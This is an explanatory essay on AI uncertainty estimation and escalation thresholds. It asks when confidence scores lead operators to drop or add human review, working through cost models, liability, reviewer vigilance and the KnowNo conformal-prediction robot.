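# Uncertainty estimation and the removal of human review in deployed AI systems

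## The claim, the rival view and the basic terms

Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that deals with scores meant to show how likely a system's output is to be wrong. The operator (the company or public body that runs the system) can use these scores to divide the work, letting the system handle cases with good scores on its own and sending the rest to a person. Engineers mostly build these scores for safety, but a score that identifies doubtful cases also identifies the ones that no longer need review, so it can lead operators to remove people from the process.

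Mail sorting is an example. A machine photographs the address on a letter and tries to read it. If it fails, the image goes to a Remote Encoding Center of the United States Postal Service (USPS), where a clerk, or "keyer", works out the address and types in codes that send the letter on. In the 1990s the machines could read fewer than half of the addresses, and now they read about 99%, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). The number of encoding centres fell from 55 in the late 1990s to one today. The Postal Record (2022), a magazine for letter carriers, reports that there were once about 32,000 keyers and that about 870 remained in 2022.

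Machine reading did not cause all of that decline, since people also stopped writing letters by hand. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) put the keyers' work in 1997 at 19 billion images; the last centre's 2.3 million a day come to roughly 840 million a year. The remaining keyers get the harder images, because the machines took the easy ones. The 99% is the share of addresses that the machines read alone, and does not measure how many of those they misread.

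### Terms

In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases where its confidence score passes a threshold and abstains on the rest. Abstention means withholding an answer, whether or not anyone else then handles the case. Escalation means passing the case to a person, or sometimes to a stronger system, and the escalation threshold is the confidence below which this happens. If the operator lowers this threshold, fewer cases reach a person.

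A human checkpoint is a point at which a person must approve, read or decide before the output takes effect. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents (AI systems that act through software tools) by the role left to the user. Their approver role is a human checkpoint but their observer role is not, because only the approver must act before the output takes effect. They also treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still have little autonomy.

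Two numbers describe how such a system performs. The automated share, which the technical literature calls "coverage", is the fraction of cases the system handles without a human check. The error among automated cases, or "selective risk", is the error rate on that fraction.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy and with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets nine right. The table gives three invented sets of confidence scores for those ten answers.

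| Cases | Answers | Flat scores | Low scores | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | all right | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 6 to 9 | all right | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | wrong | 90% | 50% | 80% |

Accuracy is 90% in every column. The flat scores are perfectly calibrated, since nine of the ten answers at 90% are right, but they are useless for deciding what to escalate. Any threshold up to 90% lets all ten answers through, including the wrong one, and any higher threshold sends all ten to a person. The low scores are badly calibrated, since every answer at 60% is right, but a threshold of 55% escalates only the one mistake. The bad calibration still matters, because an operator who trusted the scores and required 90% confidence would escalate everything. The graded scores are calibrated in both groups, with five out of five right at 100% and four out of five at 80%. They are also of some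 use, because a person can find the error by reading only the five answers at 80%. A system doesn't have to be good to be calibrated, since one that gets half its answers right and scores each at 50% is calibrated too.

The low scores rank the system's own errors well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the word "discrimination" for a score's ability to separate successful cases from unsuccessful ones. A common measure of discrimination, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) applies to agents, takes every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counts how often the right one has the higher score. The example has nine such pairs. The low scores put all nine in the right order, the graded scores put five in the right order and tie on four, and the flat scores tie on all nine.

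A system that ranks its cases perfectly places every case it gets right above every case it gets wrong. If its overall accuracy is *a* and the operator automates the top-ranked share *c*, accuracy on the automated cases is 100% when *c* is no larger than *a*, and *a*/*c* when it is larger. A system that is right 90% of the time could therefore, in principle, handle 90% of its cases without review and make no errors. Real systems fall short of this limit, and recalibrating them does little to help, because most recalibration rescales the confidence scores without reordering the cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) tests this on image classifiers. Temperature scaling, the most widely used recalibration method, brought stated confidence closer to accuracy but left the gap to the limit nearly unchanged. Combining five separately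 trained networks, which does reorder the cases, helped most.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is ambiguous. An address in a format missing from the training data is novel, and its score may be unreliable because the model was not trained on such cases. When Rabanser and Papernot tested their classifiers on data less like the training data, such as cancer-detection images from a different hospital system, abstention stopped isolating the easy cases and the classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence.

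### History of the reject option

The idea began with machines that read characters. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper by C.-K. Chow. Chow's later *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting cases and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The rule is to reject a case when the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalty for a rejection. In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener plotted the trade-off as a curve, with the share of cases automated on one axis and the error among those cases on the other. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to modern neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Because penalties are often hard to state, they let the user choose an error rate instead. Their method, which they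 called a "dial", sorts a set of labelled cases by confidence and searches for a threshold that automates as many cases as possible while keeping a statistical bound on the error under the chosen rate.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that raising the ceiling on error let the network handle more images alone. They counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. With a ceiling of 1% error, their better network handled 38% of the test images alone. That share rose to 59% at 2%, 88% at 5% and 95% at 7%, and the measured error stayed under the ceiling each time. They wrote that this opened the way to running deep networks in "mission-critical applications", and gave medicine as an obvious example, with human experts taking the rejected cases.

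*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the trade-off between automation and error. An operator can fix the error rate and automate as many cases as that allows, or fix the share of cases to automate and accept the lowest error rate achievable at that share. An operator that starts from a staffing budget is doing the second, so it doesn't choose its error rate.

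### The claim

Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and the acceptable error rate is 1%. Without an uncertainty score, nobody can tell which cases are likely to be wrong, so a person has to read them all. A good score lets the operator find a large group of cases with an error rate under 1% and stop paying people to read them, even though the system's answers are no better than before. In its strongest form, the claim is that better uncertainty estimates make unattended operation acceptable, the savings in wages make it profitable, and the main effect of better estimates is therefore fewer human checkpoints.

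The closest published argument is in *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023). It concerns alignment, the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended, and describes a "dangerous valley" in which a partial improvement can make a system safe enough that the developer gains by deploying it, but not safe enough for the deployment to be good for society, because part of the harm falls on other people. The paper also warns that safety work can create a false sense of security, so that people skip precautions they would otherwise take. Guest and colleagues still support the work because they expect measures such as licensing, which lets a regulator block a deployment, to deal with most of the problem. Their subject is large-scale accidents and misuse, but the mechanism applies to uncertainty estimates with little change.

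Researchers on uncertainty supply the other half of the argument when they explain why their field matters. In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the unreliability of language models a "critical barrier to deployment" in areas like medicine, law and finance. They propose using uncertainty to control a model while it works, so that it abstains, asks a question or looks something up, instead of attaching a score to the finished answer as older methods did. If they are right about the barrier, unreliability was also one of the reasons people were kept in the process.

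### The rival view

The opposite view is that companies will deploy agents anyway, so better uncertainty estimates will have little influence on whether a system runs unattended. They will mostly affect what the system does when it gets into difficulty, and an agent that stops when unsure will do less damage than one that carries on.

The premise appears in a comment on *Machines of faithful obedience*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The commenter writes that the failures of chat systems and coding agents are tolerable for now because a responsible person receives their outputs, but does not expect this arrangement to last long. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states the conclusion in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), where it describes training a model to recognise and act on its own uncertainty as "an important safety property" that complements permission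 systems and human oversight. The paper also provides some evidence for the premise, since users of Anthropic's coding agent switch off manual approval more often as they gain experience.

In the same article, however, Anthropic opposes rules that would make a person approve every action, arguing that they add friction without necessarily adding safety. It also reports a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them in practice. Anthropic sells these agents and so has an interest in the answer, but its statement about uncertainty may well be true. The article shows that the two views are compatible in practice, since a company can train its agents to stop when unsure and also argue for fewer compulsory approvals.

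Most of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the uncertainty score, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of 100,000 cases, and a person reads every case but misses one error in ten. Of the 5,000 errors, 500 get through. Now suppose a score lets the system handle 80,000 cases alone with an error rate of 1%, so 800 errors go unreviewed. The person reads the other 20,000 cases, which contain 4,200 errors, and misses 420 of them. In total, 1,220 errors get through, more than twice as many as before, while the person reads a fifth as many cases. But if nobody had been reading any cases before, introducing the score and this partial review would have cut errors from 5,000 to 1,220.

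An operator can remove some checks and let fewer errors through, but only if reviewers read more carefully when they have fewer cases. A person with 100,000 cases to review may skim and miss one error in three, which lets about 1,670 through. If that person reads only 20,000 cases and misses one error in ten, the total falls to 1,220, including the errors in the 80,000 unread cases. This is probably the best argument for selective automation where review already exists. However, reviewers may not read more carefully, especially if the cases left for them are the hardest fifth.

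### The "safetywashing" study

Critics had earlier argued that much safety research is ordinary capability research under another name. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to settle this by measurement. It collected the results of 27 base models and 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. It then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the models' results differ most. Finally, it compared how the models ranked on each safety benchmark with how they ranked on capability. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

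The correlation between calibration and accuracy depended on the calibration measure. For this comparison, Ren and colleagues used plain accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, for language models and on ImageNet for image models. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the typical distance between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation with accuracy of only 20.1% on MMLU and 15.2% on ImageNet. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, had correlations of 95.5% and 98.5%.

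This is because the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy among answers with a given confidence. The second term shrinks as a model gets more accurate. The flat scores in the table above have a calibration error of zero and a second term of 0.9 × 0.1, so their Brier score (in its simplest form, for right and wrong answers) is 0.09. A system that is right 99% of the time and gives every answer 99% confidence scores about 0.01, although it is no better calibrated. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended RMS calibration error for comparing models.

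That suits their purpose, but it discards information that is useful for escalation. The graded scores have a Brier score of 0.08, against 0.09 for the flat ones, because the second term also rewards a score that separates good answers from bad. Both have an RMS calibration error of zero. The low scores are the only ones that identify the mistake exactly, yet they do worst on both measures. In later work, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports calibration and discrimination separately, alongside the Brier score, and Rabanser and Papernot's experiments show that improving calibration can leave discrimination unchanged. The models in the 2024 study, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are far behind those now in use, so its exact correlations apply to that generation of models.

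By the RMS measure, calibration research is distinct from capability research. The study does not refute the separate claim about human checkpoints. Ren and colleagues do mention a related argument among the intuitive arguments they call dubious, which is that self-driving cars were not yet widespread because they were not robust enough, so work on robustness was really work on capability. They object to settling such questions by intuition. A safety property can be real and separate from capability and still be what allows an operator to remove human reviewers.

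### Questions for each case

Which view fits a given system depends on the answers to six questions:

- What human review existed before?
- What signal replaced it, and was it an uncertainty estimate at all?
- Who sets the escalation threshold?
- Who bears the errors among automated cases?
- How good is the human check, both the one that went away and the one that is left?
- Can anyone still detect an error after the system has acted?

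Most of the answers are reassuring for mail. Keyers take a speed and accuracy test twice a week, and someone who receives a misdelivered letter can see that it is not theirs. But when software wrongly clears a medical image as normal, the error may go unnoticed for years.

Detection can also become less reliable over time. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, like those of conformal prediction (a related method that produces sets of possible answers), depends on labelled cases that resemble the new ones. In many jobs those labels come from people checking the work, so an operator that stops checking the easy cases also stops collecting labels for them. Unless it pays for random audits, the error rate it quotes will still be the one measured when the checking stopped.

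## Why an operator lowers or raises the escalation threshold

An operator with a confidence score still has to decide how much confidence is enough to skip human review. The simplest account compares the cost of having a person review a case, *c_l*, with the average cost of acting without review. If the system's answer is right with probability *p* and an error that takes effect costs *c_w*, that average is (1 − *p*) × *c_w*. Escalation is cheaper when this exceeds *c_l*, which happens when *p* is below 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 0.98.

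This is Chow's rule of 1970 with a price assigned to each outcome. In *Act or Escalate?*, which also measures the thresholds that language models use in practice, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold has the lowest expected cost if the scores are calibrated. They also show that a constant bias in the scores shifts the effective threshold. If a system overstates its confidence by 3 points, a threshold of 0.98 works like one of 0.95, so the system handles some cases alone that have a 4% chance of error. An operator can therefore lower the real threshold without changing the setting, by trusting inflated scores. The scores don't have to be exact everywhere, though, because all that matters is which side of the threshold they fall on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. Confusing 98.5% with 99.9% has no effect here,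 but confusing 97% with 99% changes who decides the case.

The operator rarely pays for all the harm an error does. If the operator bears a share *s* of that harm, an error costs it *s* × *c_w*, and its threshold becomes 1 − *c_l*/(*s* × *c_w*). With *s* = 0.25, the $100 error costs the operator $25 and the threshold drops to 0.92. With *s* = 0.05, it drops to 0.60. Once *s* is below 0.02, an error costs the operator less than a review does, so the operator never escalates.

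### Two offices

Two hypothetical offices handle 1,000 cases each. A review costs $2 and an error costs $100. In this first version of the example, each office pays for all the harm, and reviewers catch every error.

Office A has 800 easy cases with a 1% error rate and 200 hard ones with a 21% error rate, for an average of 5%. Each error costs $100 and each review costs $2. Without a signal that separates the two groups, the office treats every case as a 5% risk with an expected cost of $5, so it reviews all 1,000 cases for $2,000. With the signal, it reviews only the hard cases, because an easy case has an expected cost of $1, which is less than the price of a review. The 200 reviews cost $400 and the eight errors missed in the easy cases cost $800, so the total falls to $1,200.

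Office B has 900 easy cases with a 0.5% error rate and 100 hard cases with a 10.5% error rate. Together they produce 15 errors, an average rate of 1.5%. Without a signal to show which cases are hard, the expected cost of errors is $1.50 for every case, so the office reviews none of them. With a signal, the office can see that the expected cost is $10.50 for each hard case, so it reviews those, and errors fall from 15 to between four and five.

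The same technique removes 800 reviews in Office A and adds 100 in Office B. A review is worth doing when the error rate is above 2%, and A's average rate is above that while B's is below it. So the claim that uncertainty estimates remove human checks fits systems that operators don't yet trust to run alone, and the rival view fits systems that already run alone.

Liability can move an office from one group to the other. If Office A bears a quarter of the harm, its average case costs it only $1.25, and with no signal it would have automated everything. The hard cases cost it $5.25 each, so a signal now adds review. If it bears 5% of the harm, even the hard cases cost it only $1.05 each, and it reviews nothing however well the signal separates the two groups. (A signal that picked out each individual error would still be worth acting on, since a certain error costs the office $5, but real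 scores don't do that.)

| Office | Share of harm borne | Reviews, no signal | Reviews, with signal | Errors, no signal | Errors, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 8 |
| A | 25% | 0 | 200 | 50 | 8 |
| A | 5% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 100% | 0 | 100 | 15 | 4.5 |

A signal leads Office A to add review when the share is between about 10% and 40%, and to remove review when the share is above 40%. Between 10% and 40%, the office would review nothing without the signal, so the added review doesn't show that low liability is good for oversight.

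The worst result comes when an office bears enough of the harm to review every case if it has no signal, but too little to keep doing so once it has one. Suppose an error in Office A does $400 of harm and the office bears a quarter of it, so each error again costs the office $100. With no signal, it reviews everything, and the total cost to everyone is $2,000. With a signal that works well, it reviews 200 cases and lets through eight errors, which do $3,200 of harm. The office saves $800, but the total cost to everyone rises to $3,600. This is the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe.

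Some harms are hard to price. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) adds up the costs of computing, retries, review and expected failures, but it leaves out severe harms, such as a serious clinical error, and caps their probability instead. A cap can require more review than prices would. If Office A could let through at most five errors, it would also have to review 300 of its easy cases, although each of those reviews costs $2 and prevents $1 of priced harm.

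### Reviewers who miss errors

Selective review can let through fewer errors than full review if people read more carefully when they have less to read, as in the earlier example with 100,000 cases. Suppose Office A's reviewers miss 80% of errors when they read everything, but only 30% when they read just the hard cases. Full review lets through 40 of the 50 errors. Selective review lets through about 21, which are the eight in the easy cases and 30% of the 42 in the hard ones.

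Review is also less worthwhile when reviewers miss more errors. At an 80% miss rate, reading a case in Office A costs $2 and prevents $1 of harm on average. An operator that measured its reviewers' miss rate and followed the cost rule would therefore stop full review even without a signal. If reviewers miss a share *m* of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *c_l*/((1 − *m*) × *s* × *c_w*), which falls as *m* rises.

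Researchers have long asked whether reviewers become sharper or duller when requests are rare. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), written about industrial plants and aircraft, observed that designers automate a task because people are unreliable at it, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and their skill at the task fades when they stop doing it. Norman Mackworth's earlier experiments, cited in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), had already shown that vigilance declines during long monitoring. Later work by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people pay less attention to the channels that a machine handles, according to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026).

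Economists get the same result from incentives alone. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into finding the best option, while an AI finds it with some fixed probability. The worker's effort matters less often when the AI is better, so the worker puts in less. In one version, where the AI has the final say and the worker wants what the firm wants, the worker alone would always find the best option. Adding an AI that succeeds half the time halves the worker's effort, and together they find it only 75% of the time. A firm may therefore prefer a less reliable AI, or give the worker the final decision to keep up their effort.

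In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied 181 professional recruiters who judged job applications with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and were less accurate than those with the worse one. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers of AI-written code also approved more and commented 28% less over time.

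These findings mostly concern reviewers who see every case with the machine's answer beside it. Under selective escalation, reviewers see errors more often. In Office A, a reviewer who reads only the hard cases finds an error in about one in five, compared with one in 20 for a reviewer who reads every case.

The best evidence for letting an AI decide confident cases alone comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). About 1,500 people judged whether factual statements were true, and were shown the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put it at 50%. On statements where the AI was confident, they were also less accurate than if they had copied its answer. In a second experiment, the AI decided alone whenever its probability was below 33% or above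 69%, and people decided the rest. Accuracy was 74.9%, against 72.3% when people decided everything with the same advice. Lower effort explains little of that gain, most of which came from removing cases in which people trusted their own judgement too much.

Reviewing escalated cases may also make people less alert and less skilled. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* notes the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after repeated false ones, and the cost rule produces many false alarms when errors are expensive. At a threshold of 0.98, the system is right in 49 out of 50 cases that only just qualify for review. Bainbridge's point about skill also applies, since a reviewer who sees only odd cases gets little practice with ordinary ones. The share of real errors among escalated cases probably affects alertness more than the number of requests does. A reviewer who gets ten cases a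 day and finds two errors has more reason to stay alert than one who finds an error every few weeks.

Better models reduce the value of the remaining human reviews. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web search replaced GPT-4o. The share of statements sent to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain in accuracy over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. With the newer model, people would review 139 of every 1,000 statements to avoid about four errors, or roughly 35 reviews per error. Their calculation maximises accuracy and leaves out wages. At $2 a review, avoiding one error would cost about $70. That is worth paying if the error would cost the operator $100, but not if the operator would bear only $25 of that loss.

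### Pressures that lower the threshold

The cost rule assumes that an operator can buy as many reviews as it wants at a fixed price. In practice, it has a limited number of reviewers. tianpan.co's *Abstain or Escalate*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a system that handles 100,000 cases a day. Escalating 15% of them at three minutes each takes 750 hours of work a day, or about 95 full-time reviewers. An operator with 40 reviewers will have to lower the threshold, hire more people, or let the queue grow. Anthropic expects the same problem in its own work. In a passage quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), it predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

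Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model how a sensible reviewer responds to this pressure. In their model, the main drawback of a review is the delay it causes for everything else in the queue, which grows as the queue gets busier. In one example, risky drafts become more common and, because each takes longer to deal with, congestion gets worse. The probability of error needed to trigger a check then rises from about 11% to 33%, so the confidence threshold falls from 0.89 to 0.67 even though the work has become more dangerous. The result is theoretical, but operators do revise their rules after a surge, as Waymo did after a power cut in San Francisco led its robotaxis to send remote staff a flood of confirmation requests.

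Competition on price and speed can push an operator to lower its threshold. If Office A has an uncertainty signal and pays for all its errors, its costs are $1.20 a case. A rival that bears 5% of the harm from its errors and reviews nothing has costs of $0.25 a case and answers sooner. If customers can't tell which office makes more errors, Office A loses business unless it lowers its threshold too.

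There is little direct evidence on how competition affects review, but research on AI races suggests a similar effect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the faster, unsafe option more often when they fell behind, and chose it frequently even when the personal risk was highest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that each count only a third of the danger they create, which is equivalent to setting *s* to one third. If one laboratory slows down alone, the reduction in risk is 27% of what a rule binding all three would achieve. The model's figures are illustrative and concern catastrophes, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in areas such as insurance claims.

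The third pressure is risk compensation, which means using a safety gain to take on more risk. *AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a climber whose chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher and has further to fall. An operator can do this without dismissing anyone. If Office A keeps enough staff for 1,000 reviews, it can handle 1,000 cases without a signal and 5,000 with one. The number of reviews stays the same, but 40 errors now get through instead of none.

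Sam Peltzman gave an economic account of this behaviour in 1975, and Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982 that people aim for a personal target level of risk. James Hedlund's 2000 review, summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), found the effect in some settings but not others, depending on whether people could see the safety measure, whether they thought it worked, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour and how much control they had. An operator with a confidence score meets all four conditions because it can measure how well the score works, saves money by escalating less, and sets the threshold. But nearly all the research is about personal injury and health, so extending it to companies is an inference.

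The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* explains that added risk-taking may cancel some, all or more than all of a safety gain. In Gan's model, it cancels some. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

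### Pressures that raise the threshold

Liability raises the threshold by raising *s*, but only for errors that somebody notices, proves and collects damages for. If people notice half of the errors and can prove half of those, the operator pays for a quarter of the harm even if courts award full damages. Awards would have to be four times the loss for the operator to bear all of it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) applies this arithmetic to contracts in which a provider promises to pay if its service fails. The promised sum must be at least the loss divided by the probability of proving the failure, but no more than the provider can pay or a court will enforce. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

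The limit on what a provider can pay is an old problem in the economics of law. A company with $1 million in assets that causes $20 million of harm bears at most 5% of it, the share at which Office A reviews nothing. Proof may become easier in the European Union, where member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive. According to Bauer, the directive adds duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Easier proof would raise *s* without raising damages. The EU dropped a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

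Liability can also produce review that is mostly a formality. A court or regulator can see that a company appointed and trained a reviewer but, as Bauer notes, can't easily see whether that person can catch an error. In a study Bauer cites, 40 clinicians read knee scans with AI help, and 45.5% of the errors they made with it were due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

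Insurance can raise or lower the escalation threshold. A policy that covers errors for a flat premium reduces the operator's share of the harm, which lowers the threshold. An insurer that inspects the system and charges more for risky settings gives the operator a reason to raise it. From January 2026 some insurers excluded generative AI from their cover, which leaves providers to pay for errors out of their own capital. A rich company then bears more of the cost of its errors, while a poor one may go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid.

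Audits and reputation both depend on finding errors. If Office A rechecks a random 5% of its 800 automated cases, it reads 40 cases for $80 and finds an error in fewer than half of its batches. If the true error rate tripled to 3%, it would find about one error per batch and might need many batches to be sure the rate had changed. Reputation works without audits when customers can recognise a mistake, such as a misdelivered letter, but it does little when they can't.

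There is little field evidence on how managers weigh these factors when they set a threshold. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports the closest evidence, a survey experiment with 1,205 responses in which managers read about a job with either simple or complex tasks. They rated human oversight of AI output as more important when the tasks were complex, but complexity had a considerably larger effect on how likely they thought AI was to replace the worker. The managers rated importance on a scale, without having to consider a reviewer budget or a queue of waiting cases.

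## Robots and phone agents that ask for help under a statistical guarantee

An operator can fix an error rate and use past cases to set the escalation threshold, instead of pricing each review and each error. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this for image classifiers in 2017. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did it for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. (Allen Ren, the lead author, is not the Ren of the *Safetywashing* study.) Their system, KnowNo, came from Princeton University and Google DeepMind. To its authors' knowledge, it was the first to apply conformal prediction to planning with a language model. Later systems, including one for phones, also fix the permitted failure rate and then ask people for as little help as that rate allows.

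### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. KnowNo has a language model write four possible next actions and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It gives the model the five options as a multiple-choice question and uses the probability the model assigns to each answer's letter as its confidence in that option. It keeps the options whose confidence reaches a cut-off. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, the robot asks a person to choose among them, and the person stops the robot if none of them is right.

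The multiple-choice format matters because the probability a language model gives to a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length. When Ren and colleagues used sentence probabilities instead, the robot asked for help more often at the same target. On instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", it asked every time, compared with 79% of the time with multiple choice.

Suppose the cut-off is 30%. If the model gives 50% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, both options stay and the robot asks. If it gives them 80% and 12%, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking. The robot also acts alone if the plastic bowl gets 40% and no other option gets more than 25%, even though the model's estimate implies a 60% chance that this choice is wrong. The cut-off only determines which options count as plausible, so a low cut-off doesn't mean that the robot is reckless,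 and the model can be unsure even when only one option remains.

### Where the cut-off comes from

KnowNo calculates the cut-off using conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. The method turns any confidence score into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the version that KnowNo uses.

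The operator first chooses a permitted miss rate, *e*, which is the share of cases in which the set may leave out the right option. It also needs *n* past cases in which somebody has marked the right option. Each past case gets a score, equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely. The operator sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

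⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *e*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases. With *e* = 0.15, the formula gives 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the operator takes the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option in which the model has at least 30% confidence.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the new case in with the old ones would not change their statistics. If nine past cases and one new case are exchangeable, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. With *e* = 0.2, the rank used for the cut-off is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The new score has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest of the ten, in which case it is no higher than the eighth smallest old score. The model's confidence in the right option then reaches the cut-off, so the set contains that option.

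With 400 past cases and the 341st score, the same reasoning gives a probability of 341/401, or 85.04%. The formula uses *n* + 1 because the new case counts as one of the group. Using the 340th score, because 340 is 85% of 400, would give 84.8%, slightly below the 85% target.

Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are random noise, but the prediction sets then become large and useless. A robot with such a model would meet its target by asking for help with nearly everything.

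Because a person answers the robot's questions, this coverage guarantee also limits how often the plan fails. If the right option is in the set, either it is the only one and the robot carries it out, or the person picks it from the list. The plan fails only when the set leaves out the right option, which happens in at most a fraction *e* of cases. This assumes that the person always answers correctly, which Ren and colleagues list as a limitation of their work.

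The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 past cases that an operator might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a lower rate. The researchers therefore tightened *e* until there was a 99% chance that the set they had would meet the target. For an 85% target, this moves the cut-off from the 341st score to about the 357th, which lets more options through and makes the robot ask more often.

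A task with several steps also breaks the assumption of exchangeability, because each action changes what the robot faces next. KnowNo treats the whole task as a single case and scores it by the step at which the model had least confidence in the right action. If that step passes the cut-off, all the others do too, so the guarantee covers the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) still describes exchangeability as less plausible when an agent acts in sequence.

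### What KnowNo achieved

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, following instructions that were vague about the object, the position or the number. With a target of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than any method Ren and colleagues compared it with. It asked for help in 18% of trials when the object was vague, 69% when the position was vague and 79% when the number was vague.

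Three experiments used real robots. In one, an arm with partial information about a person's tastes sorted three toy food items to match them. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away objects. The third was a short test of a two-armed robot using only ambiguous instructions. The robot succeeded in nine of ten trials and asked for help in nine. The food and kitchen experiments mainly compared the method with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their confidences sum to a chosen total, with no calibration on past cases. Ren and colleagues set that total so that both methods would produce equally good plans, then compared how often each asked for help.

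| Experiment | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

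The sorting experiment had only 50 trials for each method, so the true success rate could be several points above or below the measured 74%. In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of tasks, short of the 85% target, because the guarantee covers only the plan and the robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time. The guarantee also depends on the robot having correctly identified the objects in front of it.

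KnowNo added human checks compared with a robot that never asks for help. That robot got the sorting plan right 41% of the time, and KnowNo raised this to 76% by involving a person in more than half of the steps. This fits the rival view that uncertainty estimates mostly improve systems that would otherwise run alone. But KnowNo removed human checks compared with Simple Set, asking fewer questions while producing equally good plans. Simple Set asked at 87% of steps when it used the 75% target directly, without the adjustment.

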